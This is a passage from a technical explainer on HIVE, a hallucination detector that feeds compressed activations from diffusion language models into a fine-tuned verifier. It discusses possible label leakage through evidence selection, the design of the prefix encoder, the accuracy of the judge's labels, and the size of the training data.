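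Uniform selection also gives mixed results. Its AUROC is 0.20 points below that of the text-only verifier, within sampling error, but its AUPRC is 1.47 points higher. Evidence chosen by a fixed rule therefore seems to help with the most suspicious answers, even if it doesn't improve the overall ranking.

### Can the choice itself give away the label?

The selector learns from the same correctness labels as the verifier, and the verifier's prompt shows which units it chose, so the selection itself could signal whether an answer is correct. For instance, the scoring network might give layer-27 units high scores only when their content suggests an error. The number 27 would then appear in the prompt mostly for wrong answers, and the verifier could learn to reject "Leda" whenever that number appears, without using the vectors at all. There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 16 units from 224, far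 more than the two needed to encode a verdict.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of leak in *Have We Learned to Explain?* with pictures of handwritten digits. They used L2X, a method that trains a selector to pick informative pixels and a predictor to name the digit from those pixels. When the selector could pick only one pixel per picture, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness isn't enough to identify a digit, but a selector that recognises the digit can signal it to the predictor by picking a different pixel position for each digit.

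To expose the leak, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator on randomly chosen pixels. Random choices contain no hidden code, so the evaluator had to learn from the pixels' content. Its accuracy on L2X's selections was 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. In the task of recognising an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, accuracy fell from 75.0% with L2X's own predictor to 54.0% with the evaluator.

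Leaving something out can also convey information. *Hide&Seek* (2026) constructs a selector that omits a feature whenever its value falls in a certain range, and a matching predictor that treats the omission as evidence that the value is in that range. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) raises a similar concern about text, arguing that when a system selects a passage and then classifies it, the selector may already have determined the class and picked a passage to produce it.

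L2X trains its selector and predictor together, which lets them develop a shared code. A code could also develop in HIVE, even though HIVE finishes training the selector before it trains the verifier, because the selector trains together with the probe, whose input includes the embeddings of the chosen steps and layers. The verifier could then learn the code from the labels. It can see which steps and layers were chosen from the list in the prompt, the order of that list, and the step numbers, layer numbers and selector weights that HIVE adds to the prefix by default.

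A leak of this kind would not invalidate HIVE's accuracy. The selector has no labels at test time, so any information its choice carries about an answer must come from the target model's activations. But the verifier might then be relying on the information in the selector's choice instead of the contents of the 16 vectors. The concentration of choices on certain steps and layers would also be weaker evidence of where Dream's errors arise.

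Training the selector and verifier on the same data could make HIVE less accurate. The selector's choices may match the labels more closely on answers it has trained on than on new ones, so a verifier trained on those same answers could learn to rely on the choices too much. Training each on a different half of the data would avoid this.

The existing results don't show whether HIVE has such a leak. Uniform selection gives every answer the same list, so the choice of list can't reveal anything about the answer, and most of HIVE's advantage disappears. A leak would explain the loss, but so would poorly chosen layers or a verifier that wasn't retrained. When Zhao and colleagues removed the prefix from a trained verifier, AUROC fell to 86.64. This is some evidence against a leak through the prompt, because if the list stayed in the prompt, it wasn't enough to maintain HIVE's accuracy by itself.

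The most direct control would be to retrain the verifier on the question, the answer and the list of chosen step-layer pairs, without the vectors. A score clearly above the text-only verifier's 88.54 would show that the choice of pairs carries information about the label. The reverse control would use the same 16 pairs for every answer, the ones the selector chose most often in training, and retrain the verifier on their vectors. A score near 92.36 would show that the vectors are informative even when the choice is not. Jethani and colleagues' approach, training on random selections and testing on the selector's, would also prevent the verifier from learning a code. However, random selections would rarely resemble the selector's concentrated choices, so the verifier would still be tested on somewhat unfamiliar input.

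### Would a different budget work better?

Zhao and colleagues report results only for K = 16. The learned selection did better than three other sets of at most 16 units, but these comparisons don't show whether 16 is a good number or whether selecting units is better than using them all.

Training a new verifier at each of five budgets (1, 4, 16, 64 and 224 units) would answer both questions for Dream. If one unit did nearly as well as 16, the other 15 would be mostly redundant. At 224, every answer would have the same set of units, so the selection could not leak information, although HIVE would have to drop the list from its prompt and output to make room. If that version matched the current AUROC of 92.36, HIVE would not need a selector to reach it.

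## How does a compressed vector become a token the verifier can use?

Each of the 16 selected evidence units is a vector of 128 numbers, but HIVE's verifier, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accepts only vectors of 3,584 numbers, the length of its token embeddings. A small network called the prefix encoder converts the units to that length. The verifier then has to learn what the new vectors mean, because its earlier training included nothing like them.

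### From prefix tuning to computed prefixes

In a language model's attention, each position has a key and a value at every layer. A later position compares its query vector with the earlier keys, and the match determines how much of each value it takes in. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, used this mechanism to steer a model without changing its weights. They put a few artificial positions in front of the input and learned their keys and values directly at every layer. They reasoned that since "Barack" in a prompt makes a model much more likely to write "Obama", a learned context might steer it through a whole task in the same way.

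The learned prefix had about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. For turning data tables into sentences, it worked about as well as fine-tuning every weight. For summarising news articles, it scored 35.05 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, while fine-tuning scored 37.25. Learning the keys and values directly made training unstable, so Li and Liang generated them with a feedforward network and discarded the network afterwards.

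Prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues published in the same year, learns only the input embeddings of the artificial positions. The model then computes their keys and values as it does for words. Li and Liang considered this option and expected it to be less expressive. In Qwen2.5-7B, an input embedding has 3,584 numbers, an eighth of the 28,672 key and value numbers that *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) counts per position (28 layers, each with four keys and four values of 128 numbers each).

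Both methods learn one prefix per task and reuse it for every input, but HIVE needs a different prefix for each answer. Image-language models likewise need different input vectors for each picture. An image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, and a projection network converts these into vectors of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. *Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes similar systems for text. One of them, xRAG, uses a frozen model to compress a document into a single vector, and a small trainable adapter turns that vector into one token for the language model.

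| Method | What it sets at each artificial position | Prefix changes with the input? | Language model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix tuning | Keys and values at every layer | No | Frozen |
| Prompt tuning | Input embedding | No | Frozen |
| xRAG | Input embedding | Yes | Frozen |
| HIVE | Input embedding | Yes | Adapted with LoRA |

Zhao and colleagues cite prefix tuning as their template, but HIVE does not set keys or values as prefix tuning does. HIVE is closer to xRAG, but its vectors come from another model's computation instead of a document, and its verifier is trained along with the encoder. This loose use of "prefix" is common. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) also learn only input embeddings and call them "soft prompts" and "prefixes" interchangeably.

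Passing keys and values instead of embeddings could preserve more detail. Li and colleagues say that this is an advantage of 500xCompressor, which shortens text by a factor of up to 480, and that it matters most when compression is heavy. It matters less for HIVE, because an embedding of 3,584 numbers can easily hold a unit of 128 numbers.

### HIVE's prefix encoder

The encoder receives the 16 units together with each unit's step number, layer number and selector weight. It projects each unit to 3,584 numbers and combines the result with a learned vector for the step, another for the layer, and a signal for the selector weight. Zhao and colleagues write that the encoder "fuses" these signals, without giving the operation. The simplest operation that keeps the length unchanged is addition:

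v = Wu + b + a(step) + c(layer) + g(weight).

Here u is the unit, W is a 3,584 × 128 matrix of learned weights, and b is a constant vector. The functions a and c look up the learned vectors for the step and layer, and g turns the selector weight into a vector of the same length.

In this form, W has 458,752 weights, and the vectors for Dream's 8 steps and 28 layers add 129,024. The encoder would have about 600,000 weights in total, or 0.008% as many as the verifier. Unlike Li and Liang's network, it must be kept after training, because every new answer needs a new prefix.

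The step and layer vectors indicate to the verifier where in the target model a unit came from. Zhao and colleagues tested the value of this information only in the selector, with Dream on TriviaQA.

| Selector | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Step and layer embeddings | 92.36 | 95.37 |
| No layer embedding | 91.43 | 94.88 |
| No step embedding | 90.93 | 93.69 |

Removing the layer embedding reduces full HIVE's AUROC lead over the text-only verifier by 24%, and removing the step embedding reduces it by 37%. The step embedding may matter more because Dream's answer is still changing during the eight recorded steps. About four of its 32 positions are still masked when those steps begin, so similar activations can mean different things at different steps.

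These drops come from a selector that chooses worse units, so they don't show whether the encoder's own step and layer vectors help. Those vectors could be redundant, since the prompt already lists the same step and layer pairs in text. Retraining the verifier with the same selected units, but without these vectors in the encoder, would test this.

### Joining the prefix to the text

The verifier's text consists of T tokens, each with its own embedding. In training, it includes both the prompt and the output that the verifier should learn to write. HIVE puts the 16 encoded vectors in front:

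[v₁, …, v₁₆, Emb(x₁), …, Emb(x_T)].

For one answer, the shapes are as follows.

| Object | Shape |
|---|---|
| Selected evidence units | 16 × 128 |
| Encoded prefix | 16 × 3,584 |
| Text embeddings | T × 3,584 |
| Combined input | (16 + T) × 3,584 |
| Attention mask | 16 + T |
| Training labels | 16 + T |

The attention mask has a 1 for each position that the model may attend to and a 0 for padding. The tokenizer produces a mask for the text only, so HIVE extends it to cover the prefix.

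During training, labels specify which token the verifier should produce at each position. A prefix vector does not stand for any token, so its position has no correct label. HIVE gives these positions the label −100, which the loss function skips, and Zhao and colleagues apply the loss only to the target output. The encoder can still learn from the loss on the verifier's output. When the verifier gets the verdict on "Leda" wrong, the gradient passes back through attention to the 16 vectors and then to the encoder's weights.

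Adding a prefix moves every text token 16 positions later. This shift should do no harm by itself, because Qwen2.5 uses rotary position embeddings (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024), which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens.

The order of the vectors and the text matters because a position in Qwen2.5 can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The 16 vectors come first, so the verifier processes them the same way whatever the question is. The question and answer tokens come later and can attend to all 16 vectors, so the verifier has to combine the text and the vectors at those later positions. If the vectors followed the answer instead, the verifier could interpret each vector in light of the text.

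Zhao and colleagues report no comparison of the two positions. Xu and colleagues found that short text prompts improved a mathematics model more as prefixes than as suffixes. Those prompts suggested ways of reasoning, so the result may not carry over to evidence about one particular answer.

The verifier writes its verdict one token at a time. The first pass processes the prefix and the prompt and stores their keys and values in a cache. Each later pass processes only the newest token and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache, so HIVE inserts the prefix only once. The cached prefix consists of 458,752 numbers, or 0.9 MB at 16 bits per number. It has the same form as a prefix in Li and Liang's method, with keys and values at every layer, but the verifier's own layers computed them from the 16 input vectors.

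### Why widening adds no information

HIVE's encoder computes a longer vector from each compressed vector, so it cannot restore anything that the projection lost. For example, appending the sum and difference of the numbers in (4, 2) gives (4, 2, 6, 2), but anyone who knows the first two numbers can calculate the others. The step and layer vectors add only which step and layer the unit came from, and the selector computes its weights from the units themselves.

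Widening is still necessary because the verifier's weight matrices accept only vectors of 3,584 numbers. It also allows the encoder to represent information along different directions, so training can map a sign of uncertainty to a direction that the verifier's layers already respond to strongly.

The encoder has to find such directions from the training examples alone. Dream was developed from a Qwen2.5 model, so some directions in its original activations may still have similar meanings in the verifier, but the random projection mixes the coordinates and hides this correspondence.

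Knowing the projection matrix would not be enough to undo the mixing. Multiplying a compressed vector by the matrix's transpose recovers only the part of the activation that lies along the 64 random directions, which on average has 1/56 of the activation's squared length. The cosine between the recovered vector and the original is then about √(1/56), or 0.13. At that cosine the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, about 82 degrees apart, so the verifier would be unlikely to recognise the recovered one. A trained encoder can do better if the activations use only a few directions.

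HIVE uses a separate random matrix for each layer, so the same sign of uncertainty produces a different pattern at each layer, which makes the task harder. If the encoder uses one matrix W for all layers, as in the formula above, it maps these patterns to different directions, and adding a layer vector cannot align them. An encoder with a separate W for each layer could map them all to the same direction. For Dream, this would require 12.8 million weights, less than 0.2% of the verifier's total.

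To test this interface separately from the quality of the evidence, researchers could add a small fixed pattern to the evidence units of a random half of the answers and train the verifier to detect it. A probe trained on the same units would show how easy the pattern is to detect. If the verifier needed a much stronger pattern or many more examples than the probe, the encoder or the verifier would be failing to use information in the units.

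### Do the verifier and target model need to be related?

If a verifier benefits from being related to the model it reads, HIVE should improve more on Dream than on LLaDA. Ye and colleagues started Dream from Qwen2.5's weights and kept the autoregressive convention that the activation at one position predicts the token at the next. LLaDA, which Nie and colleagues trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, has neither feature. It also uses a different tokenizer, with a vocabulary of 126,464 tokens, compared with the 152,064 that *Reviser* lists for Qwen2.5-7B.

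The table shows how many points of AUROC the full system gains over the text-only verifier.

| Benchmark | Dream | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | +2.34 | +1.73 |
| NQOpenLike | +2.13 | +4.60 |
| TriviaQA | +3.82 | +4.26 |
| Mean | +2.76 | +3.53 |

The mean gain is larger for LLaDA, the unrelated model, so HIVE doesn't need a closely related target. But we can't conclude from these figures that an unrelated target is better. LLaDA's lead comes entirely from NQOpenLike, which has only 1,752 test answers, so each score has a sampling error of about one point. On the other two benchmarks, the average gains are 3.08 points for Dream and 3.00 for LLaDA. The text-only verifier also averages lower on LLaDA (85.57, compared with 87.19 on Dream), which leaves more room for improvement. HIVE closes 24% of the gap to a perfect score on LLaDA and 22% on Dream.

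The random projection may explain why kinship makes so little difference. It hides any shared coordinates before the evidence reaches the encoder, so the encoder has to learn a new mapping for either model. Kinship could matter more in a system that passes full-length activations to the verifier.

Shared ancestry could also affect how well the verifier judges the text. A verifier from the same family as Dream might lack the same facts and accept more of Dream's mistakes. The results show no sign of this, since the text-only verifier scored higher on Dream than on LLaDA in all three benchmarks. But Dream and LLaDA also make different mistakes, so a cleaner test would keep the target model fixed and compare verifiers from two families, each with and without the evidence.

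### How much can one embedding hold?

A single input embedding can store a long passage of text. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, froze a language model and adjusted one vector in front of its input until the model reproduced a given passage. They started with the first token, optimised the vector until the output was correct, then added the next token and continued. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings have 4,096 numbers, one vector stored an average of 1,438 tokens from books without error.

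The model can already guess many of the words in that text without the vector. To separate out the vector's contribution, Tarasov and colleagues measured how many fewer bits the model needs to encode the passage when it has the vector. The average reduction was 4,391 bits, or about three bits per token. A verdict on "Leda" needs only one bit, and even a detailed account of the target model's uncertainty would need far fewer than 4,391. The size of a single embedding is therefore very unlikely to limit HIVE.

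That capacity comes from fitting the vector to each passage by gradient descent, whereas HIVE's encoder has to work on new answers without further training. Another experiment in *Progressive Cramming* is closer to HIVE's situation. Tarasov and colleagues restricted the vector to the form e = Wz + b, where z has 256 numbers. This form closely resembles HIVE's projection of a 128-number unit. They measured how much each vector could store, using the smaller model SmolLM2-1.7B.

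| How they fitted W and b | Tokens stored | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Separately for each passage | 957 | 3,271 |
| Jointly for 50 passages | 742 | 2,566 |
| Jointly for 50 passages, then frozen and applied to 50 new ones | 8.7 | 36 |

Capacity fell by almost 99% once W and b were fixed, even though z was still optimised for every new passage. So a projection that works very well on its training examples can be nearly useless on others. The experiment is much harder than HIVE's task, however. It used only 50 training passages, while HIVE trains on 6,130 to 62,275 answers per setting and adapts the verifier too. The remaining 36 bits would also be plenty for a verdict.

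### Storing text and reasoning about it

A vector that lets a model recite a passage does not necessarily help it answer questions about that passage. Tarasov and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice questions by placing the vector in front of the original text, so the model could still read everything it needed, as HIVE's verifier can. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.91% to 40.80%, with 25% expected from guessing. When the model had to write out answers to MMLU, a broad knowledge test, accuracy fell almost to zero. A random vector in the same place lowered accuracy only slightly, so the harm came from what the optimisation had put into the vector.

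Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* because they trained for the task itself. They took an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" and recorded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layer 12 activation for each token. A small network gave each activation a weight, and the weighted sum became a single vector. They inserted that vector at layer 2 of the same model, in place of a neutral symbol's activation. Given only the vector and the word "Italy", the model should answer "Rome".

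| Input | Accuracy, familiar tasks | Accuracy, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 34.03% | 18.45% |
| Compressed instruction | 85.35% | 63.01% |
| Full instruction | 86.92% | 94.95% |

For new wordings of the eight kinds of task in the training data, the vector recovered 97% of the benefit of the full instruction. For three new kinds of task, including naming chemical elements and adding pairs of numbers, it recovered 58%. A more flexible compressor, a small transformer that could produce any vector, recovered less in both cases (70.63% and 43.89%). The weighted sum probably generalised better because it stays close to activations that the model can already process.

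HIVE lacks this advantage, since its evidence comes from a different model and has passed through a random projection. But its task is easier in another way, because the question and answer are already in the prompt and the vectors only need to help the verifier judge that text, not carry it. Training on the verdict, unlike training on reconstruction, rewards this directly. However, HIVE's verifiers, which Zhao and colleagues train and test on the same benchmark, may also lose accuracy on unfamiliar tasks.

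Both studies support HIVE's choice to insert its vectors at the start of the network. Ardoin and colleagues got the best results from early insertion, which leaves more layers to process the vector. Tarasov and colleagues found that a model with more layers can recover more tokens from a single vector. When they kept only the first layers of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, one vector could store 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight.

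Attention weights would be a poor way to check whether HIVE's verifier uses its prefix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the crammed vector received 20% to 60% of attention in some layers, but blocking attention to it in any one of the late layers where that attention was strongest changed almost nothing. Blocking it in the first few layers left the model unable to recite the passage and restored its accuracy on HellaSwag. The same intervention would work on HIVE, by blocking attention to the 16 vectors in one group of layers at a time and measuring how far AUROC falls.

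## What is the verifier trained on, and how does it give a score?

HIVE's prefix encoder and verifier learn what the compressed vectors mean by training on labelled examples, each of which pairs an answer with a verdict on it. Another language model, the judge, produces the verdicts, so its mistakes affect both the training and every score in the HIVE paper.

### From an answer to a label

The benchmarks provide questions, each with a list of acceptable answers. The target model answers every question once while HIVE records its activations. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then compares the answer with the list. Zhao and colleagues also start the verifier from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but only the judge sees the acceptable answers.

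The judge is instructed to label an answer 1 if it means the same as any reference answer, and 0 if it doesn't or if the judge is unsure. The judge also returns a confidence value, an error type, a short reason and a "suspect span", which is the smallest piece of the answer that contains the error, copied word for word. In the Castor and Pollux case, the span is "Leda (or Leta)".

The judge writes all this in JSON, a text format with named fields, and a set of fixed rules then corrects it:

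- An answer with label 1 gets the error type "none" and an empty span.
- A suspect span must occur word for word in the answer.
- When a question asks for several things, the answer must cover enough of them. If the question were who the twins are, "Castor" alone would fail.
- When text matching against the reference answers contradicts the judge, the rules can change the label.
- When the judge's output is not valid JSON, the label is 0.

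HIVE also stores whether the answer contains a reference answer as a string, but doesn't use this as the label. A wrong answer can contain the right name, as "Leda, the mother of Helen" does when the correct answer is Helen. The matching rules could also mark such an answer correct when they overrule the judge, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how often that happens.

### The training record

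The finished record pairs the verifier's prompt with a target, a JSON object with four fields.

| Field | Value in the "Leda" record | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 0 | The judge's label, after corrections |
| Error type | Factual error | The judge's type, after corrections |
| Evidence pairs | [2, 27], [3, 27], …, [0, 24] | The selector; the prompt contains the same list |
| Rationale | A sentence that names "Leda (or Leta)" as the suspect span | A template and the judge's span |

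The record also points to the stored evidence units, so the training code can load the 16 vectors. It does not give the verifier the reference answer, which is the judge's main source of information, so the verifier has to reach the judge's verdict without it.

### Two training stages

HIVE trains its networks in two stages, and the target model's weights and the random projection stay fixed throughout.

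| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Selector and auxiliary probe | Prefix encoder and LoRA additions to the verifier |
| Also frozen | – | Selector and the verifier's original weights |
| Training signal | Correct or wrong | The tokens of the JSON target |
| Passes over the data | Up to 30 | 4 |
| Answers per update | 128 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00002 |

After stage 1, HIVE exports the 16 chosen units for every answer, and stage 2 uses these fixed choices. An error in the verifier's verdict therefore changes how the encoder represents a unit, but never which units the selector picks.

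LoRA adds a small trainable term to a weight matrix W while W itself stays fixed:

W + (α/r) × BA.

B has r columns and A has r rows. HIVE sets the rank r to 8 and α to 16, so it doubles the product BA before adding it to W. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, B and A together contain 57,344 numbers, compared with 12.8 million in W. During training, dropout randomly sets 5% of the inputs to the added term to zero, which reduces overfitting. Zhao and colleagues do not state which of the verifier's matrices they modify this way.

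The loss in stage 2 is the average surprise at each of the M tokens of the JSON target:

L = −(1/M) × Σ log P(yₜ | prefix, prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The loss excludes the prompt's tokens because the verifier always receives the question and answer and never needs to predict them. Including them would also harm the encoder. The 16 vectors come before the text, so a loss on the prompt would train the encoder to produce vectors that help predict the question and answer, which the verifier already has.

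The decision is only one token of the target, while the list of pairs takes up at least 80. But the verifier can copy the list from the prompt, so the loss on those tokens should soon fall close to zero. After that, most of the training signal will come from the decision, the error type and the suspect span, which are harder to predict.

### From two logits to a score

When the verifier reaches the decision field, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. HIVE needs only the logits for the digits 0 (wrong) and 1 (correct), which we can call z₀ and z₁. A softmax over the whole vocabulary gives the two digits the probabilities P(0) and P(1), which have the same denominator. If we assume that the token is one of these two digits, the denominator cancels:

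score = P(0) ÷ [P(0) + P(1)] = exp(z₀) ÷ [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁)].

Suppose the logits for "Leda" are z₀ = 2.0 and z₁ = 0.5. Then exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(0.5) is 1.65, and the score is 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or 0.82. Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(z₀) gives 1 ÷ [1 + exp(z₁ − z₀)], so the score depends only on the difference between the logits. Logits of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same score. Where the tokenizer can write a digit in more than one way, HIVE combines the logits. A score of 0.82 doesn't guarantee that 82% of such answers are wrong, because HIVE doesn't calibrate its scores.

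The hard decision is the digit the verifier outputs. It would be 0 for logits of 2.0 and 0.5, but also for 0.9 and 0.5, where the score is only 0.60. Losing this difference makes the hard decision much less useful for ranking answers. Because it has only two possible values, its AUROC, with ties counted as half, equals its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers and the share of correct answers that the verifier classifies correctly. For Dream on TriviaQA, the hard decision's balanced accuracy is 82.69%, while the continuous score has an AUROC of 92.36%.

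The difference is smaller when both versions give a yes-or-no verdict. Zhao and colleagues choose the score's threshold on validation data to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall (the share of wrong answers caught). They then apply this threshold unchanged to the test data.

| Verdict | F1 | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with chosen threshold | 87.76 | 88.7% | 78.5% |
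| Hard decision | 86.53 | 87.4% | 78.0% |

Most answers in this setting are wrong, so flagging every answer as wrong gives an F1 of about 76. The choice of threshold can't explain the whole 1.23-point gain, because the score identifies more of both the wrong and the correct answers, and lowering a threshold never accepts more correct ones. Other possible explanations are that the combined logits sometimes disagree with the digit the verifier writes, or that the two rows come from different runs.

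### How accurate are the labels?

Zhao and colleagues audited 120 test answers, 20 from each of the six combinations of target model and benchmark. In each group, the automatic pipeline had labelled ten answers correct and ten wrong. Two people labelled every answer independently, without seeing the automatic labels, and then settled their disagreements by discussion.

| | Correct or wrong | Error type |
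|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two annotators | 94.17% | 83.33% |
| Cohen's kappa between the annotators | 0.883 | 0.799 |
| Accuracy of the automatic labels | 92.50% | 78.33% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is full agreement. The automatic labels were wrong for nine of the 120 answers. With a sample this small, their accuracy could plausibly be from 86% to 96%.

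All nine errors seem to go in the same direction. The audit's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong answers, is 92.46. With 60 automatic labels of each kind, any split of the errors other than nine to zero would give at least 92.47. So the pipeline either rejected nine correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, or accepted nine wrong answers and rejected no correct ones. The macro-F1 is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

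The direction of the labeling errors matters because wrong answers are much more common in the full data than in the audit. If 15% of the "wrong" labels are mistaken, as nine in 60 would suggest, about 88% of all labels for Dream on NQOpenLike are right. If 15% of the "correct" labels are mistaken instead, about 97% are right.

The judge seems more likely to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones, since it has to give label 0 when unsure. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested the same judge model on 900 hand-labelled answers from other language models. Under a prompt that counted anything missing from the reference as a hallucination, it flagged 20 to 28 percentage points more answers than the human annotator. But small judges can also err the other way. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative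 Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of wrong answers and rejected only 7.3% of correct ones, even with the answer key.

HIVE's labels are still better than the judge's results elsewhere would suggest. On complete answers, Valjakka and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.44 to 0.61 between this judge and the human annotator, depending on the prompt. In HIVE's audit, the kappa between automatic and human labels is 0.85. The rule-based corrections may help. The limit of 32 tokens per answer may also help, because all seven judges in the Valjakka study agreed less with the human annotator as answers got longer.

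HIVE's annotators also used nearly the same criterion as the judge, counting an answer as correct if it matched at least one reference answer. If a true answer is missing from the reference list, the judge and both annotators may all mark it wrong, in which case the audit can't detect the error.

Error types are less reliable than the table suggests, because every correct answer has the type "none". Nine of the 26 wrong types follow from the nine wrong labels. The other 17 are among the 51 to 60 answers that both the pipeline and the annotators label as wrong, so they disagree on the error type for about three in ten of those answers.

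### What label errors do to the measured scores

If label errors are random, they make a detector look worse than it is. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, derive a relation that gives the size of the effect. Let a be the share of "wrong" labels that belong to correct answers, and b the share of "correct" labels that belong to wrong answers. Then:

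measured AUROC = (1 − a − b) × true AUROC + (a + b)/2.

In HIVE's audit, a + b is 9/60, or 0.15, whichever direction the errors go. The measured AUROC is then 0.85 times the true AUROC, plus 0.075, so a perfect detector would score 92.5%. HIVE's 92.36% for Dream on TriviaQA would correspond to a true AUROC of 99.8%.

A detector of trivia errors is very unlikely to be that good. The TriviaQA labels may be cleaner than the average across all settings, and the audit's sampling error alone would allow a ceiling anywhere from 86% to 96%. The judge's labelling errors may also not be random, and the verifier may have learned to reproduce some of them, in which case each repeated mistake is scored as correct.

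In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured both effects by scoring detectors against human labels, a language-model judge's labels, and the human labels with 15% flipped at random.

| Detector | F1, human labels | F1, judge's labels | F1, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself, with three examples in its prompt | 0.692 | 0.929 | 0.613 |
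| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned with LoRA on human labels | 0.663 | 0.708 | 0.620 |

Randomly flipping labels lowered both scores, while using the judge's labels raised them, most of all for the detector built on the judge. The judge was only 74.9% accurate on these answers, which are based on long documents, so the inflation in HIVE should be much smaller. Label errors also harmed training. When the fine-tuned detector trained on the judge's labels instead of human labels, its F1 measured against human labels fell from 0.663 to 0.643.

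HIVE's verifier resembles both detectors, since it starts from the judge's weights and trains on the judge's labels. It may also tend to treat a hedge such as "(or Leta)" as an error, or a partial name as insufficient. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and recommend testing judges and verifiers with different architectures.

The text-only verifier has the same starting weights and labels as HIVE, so the inflation should affect both, and comparing them should remove much of it. If the label errors are random, they shrink HIVE's lead, and its 3.82-point lead on TriviaQA would be about 4.5 points with perfect labels. The comparison with HIVE is less fair to baselines that don't start from the judge's weights, such as the CCS probe.

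In the Dream settings, the target model is related to the judge too, because Ye and colleagues built Dream from Qwen2.5's weights. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself, from a relative of it or from another model in its family. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found no such favouritism in two small judges. Compared with a much stronger judge, one was 14 points more lenient and the other 8 points stricter, but these gaps were similar for every model family. HIVE's labels show no clear sign of leniency towards Dream, which has a lower error rate than LLaDA on TriviaQA and NQOpenLike but a higher one on HotpotQA. This is weak evidence, since the two models may also differ in how much they know.

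Relabelling the test answers with a judge from another family would show how much the shared model matters, without any retraining. If HIVE's scores fall more than the CCS probe's, the verifier has probably learned some of the judge's labelling tendencies.

### Dataset sizes

Zhao and colleagues train a separate selector, encoder and verifier for each of the six settings. Each question provides one record per target model, and both target models use the same number of questions.

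| Benchmark | Training | Validation | Test | Wrong answers, Dream / LLaDA | HIVE's AUROC, Dream / LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQOpenLike | 6,130 | 876 | 1,752 | 82.58% / 82.84% | 85.74 / 85.71 |
| TriviaQA | 48,902 | 6,987 | 13,973 | 61.40% / 64.26% | 92.36 / 90.66 |
| HotpotQA | 62,275 | 8,897 | 17,794 | 77.51% / 75.43% | 91.76 / 90.94 |

In the table, AUROC rises by about seven points for Dream and five for LLaDA between 6,130 and 48,902 training questions, then levels off. The questions change along with the amount of data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training set size. Semantic entropy, a baseline that samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary, needs no training. For Dream, its AUROC is also about ten points lower on NQOpenLike than on TriviaQA, so something other than the amount of training data makes errors harder to detect there. For LLaDA,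 semantic entropy does about equally well on both.

If the training data has the same error rate as the whole set, Dream's NQOpenLike training data contains only about 1,070 correct answers, compared with 18,900 for TriviaQA. Because Dream's error rate is higher on NQOpenLike, this is an 18-fold drop in correct answers for an eightfold drop in questions. The verifier also gets fewer updates on the smaller set, about 3,100 over four passes compared with 24,500.

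A HIVE system trained on TriviaQA had about eight times as many training questions as one trained on NQOpenLike (48,902 versus 6,130), but its AUROC on NQOpenLike was five points lower, at 80.78. To measure the effect of dataset size alone, researchers would have to train on random subsets of one benchmark, such as 6,000, 12,000 and 24,000 TriviaQA questions, and test every version on the same answers.

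### What the rationale can explain

The rationale in the "Leda" record begins "Based on the provided hidden evidence, the base answer is likely hallucinated" and then names the suspect span. The judge chose that span by comparing the text of the answer with the reference list, and HIVE inserted the result into a template sentence. The judge never received any activations, although the rationale reads like a report on them.

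The verifier can therefore reproduce the rationale by memorising the template and copying the right words from the answer. In a short answer, those words will often be the only name that isn't already in the question. For Dream on TriviaQA, the verifier gave the target's error type for 69.76% of answers and matched the entire JSON target for 65.86%, so when the type was right, the pairs and the rationale were nearly always right too. For LLaDA on NQOpenLike, 67.39% of outputs had the right type, but only 31.11% matched the entire target.

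The order of the fields also limits what the rationale can explain. The verifier writes the decision first, so HIVE's score is final before the rationale begins. The verifier can then base its sentence about hidden evidence on the decision it has already written. Zhao and colleagues treat the rationales as auxiliary diagnostics and don't claim they are validated causal explanations.

Training a verifier to explain activations would require target text with information that the verifier could get only from the activations. For example, the text might state that "Helen" was Dream's second most likely output for the name, with a probability of 30%. Researchers could check this against Dream's output probabilities, and a verifier that read only the question and answer would have to guess.

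## How much do activations add to what the text already shows?

In all six of HIVE's settings, adding activations improves a verifier that already reads the question and answer, with an average gain of 3.15 AUROC points. Zhao and colleagues measured this against a text-only verifier, which they trained separately for each setting.

### The matched comparison

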